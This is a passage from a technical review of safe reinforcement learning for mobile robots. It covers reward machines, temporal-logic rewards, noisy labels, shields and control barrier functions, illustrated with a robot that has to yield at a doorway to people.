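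The potentials behind the intermediate rewards in these experiments had the opposite sign from those in the doorway example, so a robot that broke a decoration on the coffee task received an immediate bonus of 0.9 or 1. In theory this is harmless, because a robot that carries on instead collects the same discounted total in small instalments. The intermediate rewards helped both ordinary learning and learning from counterfactual experiences in the grid worlds, but not in the continuous ones.

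### Fetching a key before opening a door

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) compares training with a reward machine to training without one, which the earlier work did not do. Its reward machines change state when an STL formula about recent events becomes true. In the main test, an agent in a grid world has to pick up a key and then open a door, and it sees only nearby squares. Both versions used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training neural policies, with the same settings.

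Plain training rewarded the policy only for opening the door, with a larger reward for faster runs. The other version also gave the policy the machine's state and attached rewards to the machine's transitions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the reward over five training runs. The last column is inferred from these figures.

| Grid | With reward machine | Plain training | Plain runs that succeeded |
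|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.949 ± 0.022 | 0.176 ± 0.393 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.972 ± 0.006 | 0.972 ± 0.006 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.963 ± 0.013 | 0.767 ± 0.429 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.977 ± 0.002 | 0.782 ± 0.437 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.972 ± 0.017 | 0.775 ± 0.434 | 4 of 5 |
| 11 × 11 | 0.978 ± 0.005 | 0.393 ± 0.538 | 2 of 5 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.979 ± 0.006 | 0.197 ± 0.440 | 1 of 5 |

A failed run scores 0 and a quick success scores nearly 1. On the largest grid, four zeros and one score of 0.98 would produce exactly the reported mean and spread. The other rows fit the same pattern. The machine therefore made success reliable where plain training usually failed, rather than making every policy five times better.

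Gómez Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the advantage appears as the environment becomes more complex. The results on the two largest grids support this, but plain training also failed in four of five runs on the smallest grid and in none on the second smallest. On the three middle grids, a single failed run accounts for almost all of the difference. With five runs per grid, chance could explain much of this variation.

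The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the machine's memory from that of its extra rewards. A baseline with a bonus for picking up the key, but without the machine's state, would show which mattered.

The grid task resembles fetching a parcel before delivering it, but the agent can't do the steps in the wrong order because it needs the key to open the locked door. A robot can easily make an empty drop-off or enter a doorway too soon. The experiment measures how often agents finish a multi-step task, but it can't show whether they obey a rule that they could break.

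### Getting stuck, and driving too close

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also trained a cart to balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The cart received a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 per step after reaching A, and 10 per step in B. Some policies stopped at A and collected 2 per step for the rest of the episode.

To prevent this, a second machine ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues trained ten policies with this machine and ten without it. All ten policies trained with it eventually earned about 3,000 per episode, while some of those trained without it remained at about 800, which means they usually reached only A.

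A similar rule at a doorway could stop a robot from learning to wait forever. But it would also end the run before the robot delivers if a person takes a long time to come through. The cart got stuck because it received a reward at every step. The doorway machine gives a reward only on delivery, so the robot has no such reason to stop halfway.

The third task took place in a simple highway simulator. One event formula becomes true when another car has been in front and too close for ten steps. It has the same form as the rule against staying close to a person. Other formulas concern speed and keeping to the right-hand lane. Every 100,000 training steps, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested the policy on 100 episodes and plotted how many episodes satisfied each formula.

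This is more informative than reward alone. Lowering the value attached to driving outside the right lane made more episodes satisfy the right-lane formula, as it should. But the experiment had no plain baseline, so it doesn't show whether the machine reduced tailgating. The other drivers were simulated and followed simple rules for steering and acceleration.

### Rewards for partial success

A machine that rewards the robot only when the whole task is complete gives it little to learn from at first. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses this by giving propositions values between 0 and 1. For a pole on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 as the pole approaches the largest permitted angle. The monitor stores the relevant minimum and maximum values in registers and gives a reward at every step according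 to how well the run so far satisfies the formula. The number of monitor states and transitions grows only linearly with the formula's length.

Adalat and Belardinelli compared these graded monitors with true-or-false monitors and the environments' hand-written rewards on twelve tasks, none of which included pedestrians. They measured task completion at the end of each episode, using a score that the robot didn't see. The table gives the average completion percentage for seven of the tasks.

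| Task | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a two-link arm | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Swing up a pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Drive an underpowered car uphill | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| Cross a frozen lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Collect and deliver a taxi passenger | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Navigate an island beside water | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
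| Push a box without trapping it | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false monitor on eleven of the twelve tasks, including the two-link arm, where training failed with the true-or-false monitor but succeeded with the graded one. But the hand-written reward did best on nine tasks, including the taxi task, which is the closest to delivering a parcel. Adalat and Belardinelli point out that hand-written rewards sometimes use information the robot cannot observe, while their monitors used only the robot's observations and actions.

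The 95% intervals are narrow, at most about half a percentage point either way, but the conference paper doesn't give the number of training runs. The scores are averages over all training episodes, so a method that learns slowly can score badly even if its final policy is good.

For safety rules, the monitor gives a reward of zero or a fixed penalty at every step after a violation, whatever else the robot achieves. Unlike a machine that ends the run, this lets training continue after a breach. But every action then receives the same reward, so a robot that has cut in still has no incentive to back out of the doorway. The results don't include how often this penalty applied. The completion score combines several aims into one number, which for the cart and pole is the average of balance and progress towards the goal.

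Graded rewards would probably help with only some of the doorway rules. A gap of 0.7 m is clearly better than one of 0.3 m, but "the person has left" has no obvious half-way value. Adalat and Belardinelli found that distances could mislead agents in grid worlds because the distances did not account for obstacles. The same would happen if the delivery point were just behind a wall and the robot had to move away from it to reach the door.

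### Tasks with a timetable

Jagabathula and colleagues avoid storing history by turning an STL formula into a tube, a region of permitted positions that moves and changes shape over time. Any run that stays in the tube satisfies the formula. With a round tube of centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at time t is

k(r(t) − distance from c(t)),

where k is a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the tube, highest at the centre and negative outside. The policy needs only the current state and the time, whereas the reward machine of Bozkurt and colleagues has to keep a list of running timers.

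The experiments simulated a wheeled robot, a cart with a pole, and a spacecraft. The wheeled robot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two fixed obstacles. Building its tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. The spacecraft's learned policy stayed within the actuator limits, which an existing analytical controller exceeded.

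Jagabathula and colleagues illustrate these results with individual trajectories. They don't report the number of training runs, the spread or how often policies violated the formula. The cart briefly left its tube between 10 and 12 seconds. This may not have violated the formula, since the tube can be narrower than the formula requires. But as they acknowledge, even a brief exit could cause a collision elsewhere, and the method gives no firm safety guarantee.

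*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) presents a learning method that chooses when to complete each part of a task. If a task requires visits to A and B within 160 steps, the method might try visiting A at step 35 and B at step 120. It trains a policy to meet such targets and uses the policy's value estimates to find promising times. In five simulated environments, from simple navigation to a walking robot, the average task success rate was 31.6% higher than with the best competing method.

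Both methods work well when the designer or learner can plan the times in advance. At the doorway, though, the right time to enter depends on when people arrive and leave. A fixed tube might have the robot enter at 20 seconds, just as a person enters. The tube would have to change whenever someone approached, and Jagabathula and colleagues leave dynamic environments to future work. Meng and colleagues also exclude formulas with "or" and formulas with "eventually" inside "always". The yielding rule contains an implicit "or", because "if a person is coming, stay out" means "nobody is coming, or stay out". The rule limiting how long the robot stays close, G F[0,2](gap ≥ 0.8), has "eventually" inside "always".

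### Learning from people's movements

In *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Navigation*, Shamsah and Zhao (2023) combined temporal logic with recordings of real pedestrian crowds. They used the recordings to train a path planner for Digit, a two-legged robot, to predict where a person would walk next, given their destination and the recent movements of everyone within 4 m. This is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning, because the planner copies recorded paths and receives no reward.

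Human paths can be too fast or too sharply curved for Digit, so Shamsah and Zhao added STL rules that limit its forward speed, sideways speed and change of direction at each step. Violations added to the training loss. They compared planners trained with and without these rules on two scenes left out of training. The rules greatly reduced violations and barely affected the accuracy of the predicted paths. In a full-body simulation, Digit consistently fell when its planner was trained without the rules.

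Shamsah and Zhao report rule violations directly, but only in plots. Their rules protect the robot's balance rather than the people around it. A separate controller prevents collisions with the nearest pedestrian, and none of the rules cover who goes first. In one test, they replaced a recorded pedestrian with a model of the robot. The other pedestrians presumably followed their recorded paths and so could not react to it.

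No published experiment seems to have used a reward machine to train a robot to move through crowds. The closest work uses ordinary rewards. *Transformable Gaussian Reward Function for Socially-Aware Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the reward machine paper, but its title refers to a different kind of reward. *NavIsaacLab* (2026), a simulator designed for more realistic crowds, also rewards each step separately.

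| What the step brings | Reward in *NavIsaacLab* |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches the goal | 20 |
| The robot hits a person or obstacle | −20 |
| The nearest person or obstacle is less than 0.9 m away | minus half the shortfall in metres |
| None of these | 3.2 times the progress towards the goal in metres |
| Added when the robot turns fast | minus a tenth of the turning rate |

In an ordinary doorway the frame is less than 0.9 m from the robot, so this reward would penalize the robot for closeness and give it no reward for progress as it goes through. It would do this whether the robot had waited for somebody or cut in.

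The missing experiment would not be hard to set up. Researchers could train the same neural policy with an ordinary crowd reward, with that reward plus a penalty for cutting in, and with the reward, the penalty and the machine's state as an input. They could then count each policy's cut-ins per hundred encounters and its failed deliveries. Comparing the last two versions would show whether the policy needs the machine's state or only the penalty.

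### Pedestrians who always behave as programmed

The result of such an experiment would depend heavily on how the simulated pedestrians behave. In one common type of model, each person moves as if one force pulled them towards their destination and others pushed them away from people and obstacles. If the robot drives at the doorway, the simulated person moves back. Real people may refuse to move, fail to notice the robot or step the wrong way.

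A robot trained with an ordinary reward can learn to take advantage of this. In the earlier doorway calculation, waiting was worth 0.547. Cutting in is worth 0.669 if the person always stops, and less as collisions become more likely. The two are equal when the person fails to stop in about 11% of cases. Suppose 5% of people fail to stop in the simulator but 20% do in the building. The robot learns to cut in because that has the higher value in the simulator, and in the building it hits one in five of the people it cuts in front of.

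A reward machine that ends the run when the robot breaks the rule removes the incentive to cut in front of pedestrians who give way. An experiment with very compliant pedestrians would therefore show a large benefit from the machine. The benefit would probably be much smaller with pedestrians who can't see the robot, as in the training of JESSI, because cutting in front of them usually causes a collision, so the ordinary reward already teaches the robot to wait. Researchers should test each policy with several pedestrian models before claiming that a temporal rule made it more polite.

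Simulated people may also make waiting too easy. If they always walk on to their next destination, "cleared" always becomes true after a few seconds. The robot never meets someone who stops in the doorway to take a phone call or turns back before reaching it, so delivery rates are higher than they would be in a real building.

More detailed pedestrian models help only if the simulated pedestrians react realistically. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (2024) describes a robot trained to reach its goal while changing the speeds and paths of simulated pedestrians as little as possible. This aim comes closer to courtesy than collision avoidance does. But if the simulated pedestrians react too weakly to a robot passing close by, the robot will learn to pass too close.

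The simulated robot can be unrealistic too. Chen and colleagues assume that it reaches any commanded velocity instantly. Such a robot can stop instantly at the threshold, so it doesn't need to learn to brake early. A real robot with the same policy could slide into the doorway and break the yielding rule.

### Wrong labels

A simulator tracks everyone's position, so it can signal to the reward machine exactly when a person has left the doorway. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, note that nearly all deep learning methods based on formal languages use hand-designed labelling functions that rely on the simulator. In a real building, the labels come from sensors, and a single error can affect the machine long afterwards.

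| Error | Machine state | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed "conflict" | stays free | the robot may enter ahead of the person |
| False "conflict" | changes to must wait | the robot waits for a "cleared" that may never come |
| Missed "cleared" | stays in must wait | the robot keeps waiting after the person has left |
| False "cleared" | becomes free too early | the robot may enter while the person is still there |

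Some of these errors come from the sensors. In Soualhi and colleagues' set-up, the robot detects people only within its field of view and has no map. Such a robot would miss someone approaching the door from behind the robot, and it would need another way to tell whether it was inside the doorway.

Labeling errors can also distort test results. If the robot enters after a false "cleared", a machine using the same labels records no violation. The test therefore needs labels from another source, such as exact positions in the simulator or an overhead camera in a building. A shield that relies on the faulty labels can fail for the same reason.

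Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied robots that have to act on unreliable labels. They assume that the true rewards are available during training, as in a simulator, but not afterwards. They prove that the task is then equivalent to one in which the robot has to infer the reward machine's hidden state from its past observations and actions. A better detector makes learning easier but doesn't change the best possible policy, because the policy can also use the original observations.

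In the running example, a robot has to dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. At one square that contains pyrite, it assigns a 60% chance to gold. The simplest method treats anything above 50% as true, so after digging there the robot wrongly concludes that it has gold, and every later machine state is also wrong.

Keeping probabilities instead of firm conclusions can make things worse if the robot treats each dig at that square as independent evidence. After one dig, it believes with probability 0.6 that it has gold. After two digs the probability is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and after five it is 0.99. The square still contains only pyrite, and the repeated digs have given the robot no new information. Li and colleagues note that, in general, a detector that is wrong once tends to be wrong again in the same situation.

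The same mistake could lead a robot to go through a door while someone is still there. Suppose a person stands half hidden behind the door frame, and at every step the detector gives a 2% probability that they have just left. If the robot treats these estimates as independent, then after a minute, or 240 steps, it calculates a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁴⁰ = 0.992 that the person has left, even though nothing in front of it has changed.

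Li and colleagues predict the machine's state directly from the whole history, instead of predicting each label and combining the results. This predictor can learn that 240 similar views of a door frame are hardly more informative than one. In principle, it can also give the correct probabilities when the robot observes only part of the world, which label-by-label methods cannot. Li and colleagues report faster learning and higher total reward in several simulated domains. For a doorway, it would also be useful to know how often the robot acted on a false belief that it was free to go.

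The labelling function can also be learned from examples. In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the robot first learns from labelled runs which propositions are true in which situations, then uses these learned labels to calculate its own rewards while practising new tasks. The tests use an image-based grid world and a simulated robot that handles objects. Learning the labelling function saves the designer from writing detectors by hand, but it also introduces label errors into the reward. A robot rewarded according to its own labels may learn to approach the door from an angle at which its detector wrongly outputs "cleared".

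Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learn the reward machine itself from noisy labels. Their program searches for a short machine that explains the observed runs. Each unexplained run adds a penalty, which is larger when the run's labels are more certain, so the program can leave a doubtful run unexplained instead of adding states to fit it. When the robot produces a run that the current machine probably gets wrong, the program learns a new machine. At various noise levels, the resulting policies performed about as well as those with hand-written machines and better than those with a recurrent network as memory.

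These environments contain no pedestrians. Ignoring doubtful runs is a particular problem at a door, because people rarely turn back halfway, and when they do, the sensor readings are likely to be ambiguous. The program might treat these few runs as noise and learn a machine that doesn't account for them. When the owner already knows the rule, it is safer to write the machine by hand and use learning only to estimate its current state.

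## Blocking unsafe actions while the robot runs

A reward machine can make breaking a rule earn less reward than following it, but a robot has to break rules during training to learn this, and its neural policy may still break some afterwards. A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks those that could lead to a violation. The designer computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a model of how the robot and the people can move. As long as the real movements fit that model, the robot follows the rule from the first training step, however poor its policy is.

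### From a rule to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, treat the computation as a game between the robot and its surroundings. One automaton represents the rule and has an error state for violations. A second represents the model and specifies which observations can follow each action. Each state of the game combines one state from each automaton. At every turn, the surroundings choose any observation the model allows, and the robot responds with an action.

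The program first removes every game state in which the robot has already broken the rule. It then removes each state from which the surroundings have a move that leaves the robot only answers leading to removed states. It repeats this until no more states drop out. The states that remain form the winning region W. In game state g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

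where δ gives the next game state.

The repetition lets the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. In one example, a controller that opens and closes the inflow valve of a 100-litre water tank must keep each setting for three seconds and never let the tank overflow. While the valve is open, up to two litres per second flow in and possibly none flow out, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank before the controller may close it again. The shield, computed from a game with 602 states, therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

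If the model allows a person to appear in a doorway at any moment, the computation removes every state in which the robot is too close to the threshold to brake in time. The shield would then slow the robot down at every doorway, including empty ones, unless the model also guarantees that the robot sees people early enough to brake.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, the robot always has at least one permitted action and never breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some behaviour that fits the model could then lead to a violation whatever the robot did next.

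### Before or after the policy chooses

A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. It also works with a policy that has already been trained without a shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the training program can either penalize the original action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Crediting it does nothing to discourage the policy from choosing unsafe actions. A penalty usually trains the policy to avoid them, but this isn't certain, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

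In tests in two grid worlds, only the unshielded learners collected negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. One grid had a rule that the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, which has the same form as the rule against staying close to a person. Computing that shield took two seconds. In the other grid, where an opponent circled the centre, the shield prevented crashes, but most of the shielded learners settled on a longer route than necessary.

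### A robot and a person in a corridor

A small example shows how much a shield depends on its model of people. A corridor has six cells in a row, with a wall at the end of cell 1. The robot is between that wall and a person. In each step, the person moves by at most one cell, then the robot sees where the person is and also moves by at most one cell. The rule is that they never share a cell. There are 15 possible positions, written as (robot, person).

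Suppose first that the person may do anything. The computation removes positions in five rounds.

| Round | Positions removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6) | the person can step onto the robot |
| 2 | (1,3) | the person steps to cell 2 and the robot has a wall behind it |
| 3 | (1,4), (2,4) | the person steps to cell 3 and every answer leads to a removed position |
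| 4 | (1,5), (2,5), (3,5) | the same, with a step to cell 4 |
| 5 | (1,6), (2,6), (3,6), (4,6) | the same, with a step to cell 5 |

Nothing remains. A person who wants to corner the robot can always do so, and no shield exists.

An alcove beside cell 3 doesn't change the result if the person can enter it too, because they can follow the robot in. If only the robot fits, it is safe once inside, and four corridor positions remain safe: (2,6), (3,5), (3,6) and (4,6). From all the others, the person can reach cell 3 or the robot too soon. The shield for a robot in cell 3 then looks like this:

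| Person now in | Permitted moves |
|---|---|
| cell 6 | any: stay, go to cell 2 or 4, or enter the alcove |
| cell 5 | stay or enter the alcove |
| cell 4 | enter the alcove |

The robot may never enter cell 1 while the person is in the corridor, even if the person is at the far end. A delivery point in cell 1 would then be out of reach.

Finally, suppose people stop before contact, so the person never steps into the robot's cell. The robot can then always safely stay where it is, so all 15 positions are safe, with or without the alcove. The shield only has to stop the robot from driving into the person.

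The robot and the rule stayed the same, but changing the assumptions about the person and the alcove raised the number of safe positions from none to four, and then to all 15. The last result gives no protection from somebody who walks along reading a message. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work where the model is right, so any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the robot. The proof therefore remains valid even if a distracted person walks into the robot.

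*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes a shield that protects people near a robot arm. Its assumptions are easier to defend. They are that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that sensors locate the joints within a known error. Before the arm follows a planned movement, the shield checks that the arm could still stop completely before anyone could reach it. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping movement that passed. The learned policy might choose a target five times a second, while the check runs 250 times a second.

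This shield allows contact with an arm that is standing still. This rule avoids the corridor problem because a cornered robot can comply by stopping. Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using recorded human movements around an arm fixed to a table. Their rule does not cover the case of a mobile robot that stands still but is in someone's way.

### Shields that accept some risk

People are neither adversaries nor perfectly careful, so a model with probabilities may describe them better. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute a risk for every action: the lowest probability of a violation that the robot can still achieve after taking it. With a strictness δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits an action if

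δ × its risk ≤ the risk of the safest action.

At δ = 0.5, the robot may take actions with up to twice the minimum risk. The limit is 2% if the safest action has a risk of 1%, and 80% if the safest action has a risk of 40%. The shield therefore allows the largest increase in risk when the robot is already in a dangerous situation.

The service-robot study takes place in a simulated warehouse. A shielded forklift collects packages and brings them to an exit while other forklifts do the same in corridors that may be too narrow for two. The program first learned how the other forklifts behave by counting how often they took each route for each position of the shielded forklift. It then computed the shield only for the crossings nearest the exit. The table shows averages over 300 training episodes.

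| Crossings shielded | Average score | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

An episode ends when the forklift has delivered everything or has collided, so most of the remaining 29% presumably ended in collisions. No people were involved, but the same counting method could record how often pedestrians give way.

The shield checked only ten steps ahead to keep the computation manageable. Jansen and colleagues also tested it on the arcade game Pac-Man. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four it stayed at zero, because the ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround the player. Similarly, if the corridor computation stopped after three rounds, it would still list seven positions as safe, although the person can force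 contact from each of them within five steps. For a robot that acts every quarter second, a ten-step shield covers 2.5 seconds.

A second weakness is that an action's risk is calculated on the assumption that the robot behaves as safely as possible afterwards, but a shielded policy may take the next permitted risk straight away. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability. If each action carries a new 1% risk of a violation, the total risk over a hundred actions can reach 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

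Two papers from June 2026 differ on this point. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) keeps a limit for each action. It presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields and connects them to standard Python training programs in a few lines of code. The user supplies a model, a rule and a threshold such as 0.01. If no action's risk is below the threshold, the version that restricts choices beforehand offers only the least risky actions. For the version that corrects choices, the user can name a fallback, such as braking.

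Pranger and Könighofer trained five policies for each setting in two grid worlds and report the results as curves. In the first, the robot had a 10% chance of slipping sideways on tiles near lava. Shielded robots with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 seldom fell in, while unshielded robots eventually earned reasonable rewards but kept falling in throughout training. In the second, an adversary patrolled the grid. The shield used a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary could move in any way. The shielded robot learned to reach the goal while consistently avoiding capture, while the unshielded robot was caught repeatedly. The tool lists every state explicitly, so it can handle only small models. The state counts given earlier for five people and their timers are far too large for it.

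The alternative is a limit for the whole run. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a budget, the total probability with which it may still break the rule. For each action, every possible next state receives its own budget, and the average of these, weighted by probability, must not exceed the current budget. Suppose the robot starts with 5% and takes an action that has a 2% chance of an immediate violation. If the other outcomes all receive the same budget, this early risk reduces it to at most about 3.1% for the rest of the run, because 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.031 is about 0.05.

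Their method also handles unknown probabilities. The program samples what happens after each action in each state, puts an interval around each probability, and assumes the worst values within the intervals. In the corridor, it would need observations of people facing a stopped robot. If ten people have all stopped short of the robot, the 95% interval for the chance that the next one walks into it runs from 0 to 31%. If 1,000 people have all stopped short, the upper end is 0.37%. The intervals have to be wider for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence.

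Tests in six simulated tasks used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. One rule required the robot, after touching a bomb, to reach a medic within ten steps and stay for another step. Its automaton had 22 states, which gave a product of 4,950 states. The robust shields met the required safety levels in all the tests. Shields built from plain observed frequencies often missed those levels when samples were few, although they sometimes earned more reward. With very few samples, the intervals in one task were so wide that no robust shield existed.

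The required level for the deadline rule was 99%. Each evaluation had 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, which is far too few to confirm that level by counting. The claim therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that the samples come from the same environment where the robot later works. Here both environments were the same simulator, but they would differ for a shield trained on simulated pedestrians and used in a building.

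### People the robot cannot see

The shields described so far need everyone's location as input. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) remove this requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their program keeps a list of all the states the world could be in, given what the robot has seen and done. The shield permits an action only if the robot can still avoid a violation afterwards, whichever state on the updated list is the true one. This requires knowing which movements are possible but not how likely they are. If the model includes movements that never happen, a shield that only has to avoid bad states is still valid but more cautious.

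Suppose the robot in the corridor with the robot-only alcove can see only two cells ahead. From cell 3, it sees nobody in cells 4 and 5 and concludes that the person is in cell 6. It may therefore go to cell 2, but from there it can't see cell 5. If the person has moved to cell 5, staying in cell 2 is fatal, so the robot has to go straight back to cell 3 to look again. With a full view, it could have stayed in cell 2 as long as the person remained in cell 6.

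Carr and colleagues trained policies in six small grid worlds, including two with moving robots to avoid. The table shows how many episodes in a 5,000-episode training run had a violation, averaged over the six worlds.

| Setting | During training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off abruptly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
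| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was switched off abruptly, almost half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation. The policy had relied on the shield and had not learned to avoid what it was preventing. Gradually phasing out the shield exposed the policy to a few penalties and worked much better, but violations still occurred. The violations under both methods are a good reason to leave the shield on when a robot is among people.

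### Control barrier functions

Dividing a floor into cells gives a crude picture of a robot that moves smoothly. Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous motion. The designer chooses a function h of the state x that is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The robot may use a control input, such as a velocity, only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin h may shrink quickly while it is large but must shrink more slowly near the boundary. At h = 0 it cannot shrink at all, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there.

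For a robot that has to wait outside the doorway, h can be its distance from the threshold. If α(h) is h per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from a metre away and up to 0.1 m/s from 10 cm. This assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can't, the barrier must include its braking distance.

For distance from a person, h can be the gap minus 0.8 m. Suppose the gap is 1.5 m and the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. Then h is 0.7 m, so the gap may shrink by at most 0.7 m per second, and the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s or faster. If a wall prevents the robot from backing away, no velocity satisfies the condition. As in the closed corridor example, safety can be guaranteed only if the model limits what people do.

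Barriers that change with time can express deadlines. Suppose the robot is 8 m from the delivery point and must be within 0.5 m of it after ten seconds. The permitted distance could start at 8.5 m and shrink by 0.8 m every second. If somebody blocks the robot at the start, the limit falls to the robot's distance of 8 m after about 0.6 seconds. From then on the deadline requires the robot to drive forward at 0.8 m/s, while the distance rule may forbid it to move forward.

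Ruo, Sabattini and Villani (2024), in *CBF-Based STL Motion Planning for Social Navigation in Crowded Environment*, use time-varying barriers in a planner for a robot that guides a visitor. It extends their earlier planner for STL specifications. The robot has to follow these rules:

- complete a series of tasks, each within its time interval, without hitting obstacles;
- stay below a maximum speed;
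- keep the visitor within its field of view, a sector with angle β.

The third rule, which is the new one, uses two barriers, one for each edge of the sector, and the visitor is in view when both are non-negative. At every moment the planner solves a quadratic program, which is an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and, in its standard form, linear constraints. It chooses the input u that minimises uᵀQu, a weighted measure of effort, while satisfying all the rules. As printed, the speed limit applies to the sum of the two velocity components, which would allow a robot to drive diagonally at any speed. The limit is presumably meant for the speed itself.

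The test was one Matlab simulation of a three-wheeled robot that can move in any direction. The robot left its charging place when it detected a visitor, went to a home position, guided the visitor to a platform and returned through a corridor free of obstacles. Ruo and colleagues report that the robot met its specifications, but give no figures for distances, times or repeated runs. They assumed the visitor stayed at some distance from the robot, plus a little noise, so the visitor never stopped or wandered off. Despite the paper's title, the simulation doesn't test a dense crowd, and they leave predicting the visitor's behaviour for future work.

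The planner involves no learning. To use such barriers as a shield for a learned policy, a designer could have the quadratic program minimize the difference between u and the policy's output instead of the effort. The robot then follows the policy when that is safe and otherwise uses the closest safe input. If the rules conflict, no safe input exists, and the designer still has to decide what the robot should do.

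### The freezing robot problem

A shield's usual fallback is to stop the robot, but in a dense crowd, stopping may be the only action it ever permits. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A planner predicts where each person might go, and when those regions cover every path, the robot stands still or makes pointless detours. It breaks no safety rule, but it doesn't make its deliveries either.

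The distances below, which a mobile robot needs clear in front of it, show how early this begins. They assume that the robot must be at rest before anyone can reach it, as in the shield by Thumm and Althoff, that people move at up to 2 m/s, and that the robot reacts instantly and brakes at 1 m/s².

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Clear distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1 s | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.13 m |
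| 0.25 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.53 m |

The robot could usually drive at full speed in a quiet hospital corridor. It would have to move very slowly in a busy one, where somebody is nearly always within a metre, and it would stop at a crowded doorway.

Learning can lead to the same result without a shield. In one of the grid worlds used by Carr and colleagues, a learner settled in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach and never headed for the goal. Its total reward was −100 per episode, compared with 991 for the best policy.

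Better predictions help when the planner is unsure where people will go, and regions estimated from recorded movement can be much smaller than worst-case ones. But Trautman and Krause argued that even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk might find no gap in a dense crowd. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats everyone's path as fixed ignores this.

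### Getting the robot moving again

Adding a deadline to the shield's rule, such as delivery within two minutes, is meant to prevent freezing but makes the problem worse. A person who stands in the doorway can force the robot to miss the deadline, so the computation removes every state from which the robot still has to pass the doorway. Carr and colleagues require only that the goal remain reachable. Their shield blocks moves into dead ends, and a robot that keeps trying all permitted actions will eventually reach the goal, with no limit on how long it takes. In one world, a policy that chose randomly among the permitted actions reached the goal in only 8% of episodes. If the model allows a person to block the only doorway forever, the goal is not reachable in this sense and no such shield exists.

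Bounded waiting, like the thirty-second release condition suggested earlier for the yielding rule, helps when someone is chatting beside the door and there is room to pass, but not when that person fills the doorway, because the rule against contact must not lapse. The time limit must also be long enough that the robot doesn't push in on someone who walks slowly. Ranked rules, as in the rulebooks described earlier, give the designer a more general way to decide which rule lapses first.

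The robot can also ask people to move, for example by speaking. The designer models the request as an additional action and has to specify how people respond. If people always step aside within ten seconds of a request, the shield can rely on the path clearing. If each request works half the time, at least one of five will succeed with a probability of about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent. They often won't be, since a person wearing headphones who missed the first request will probably miss the fifth.

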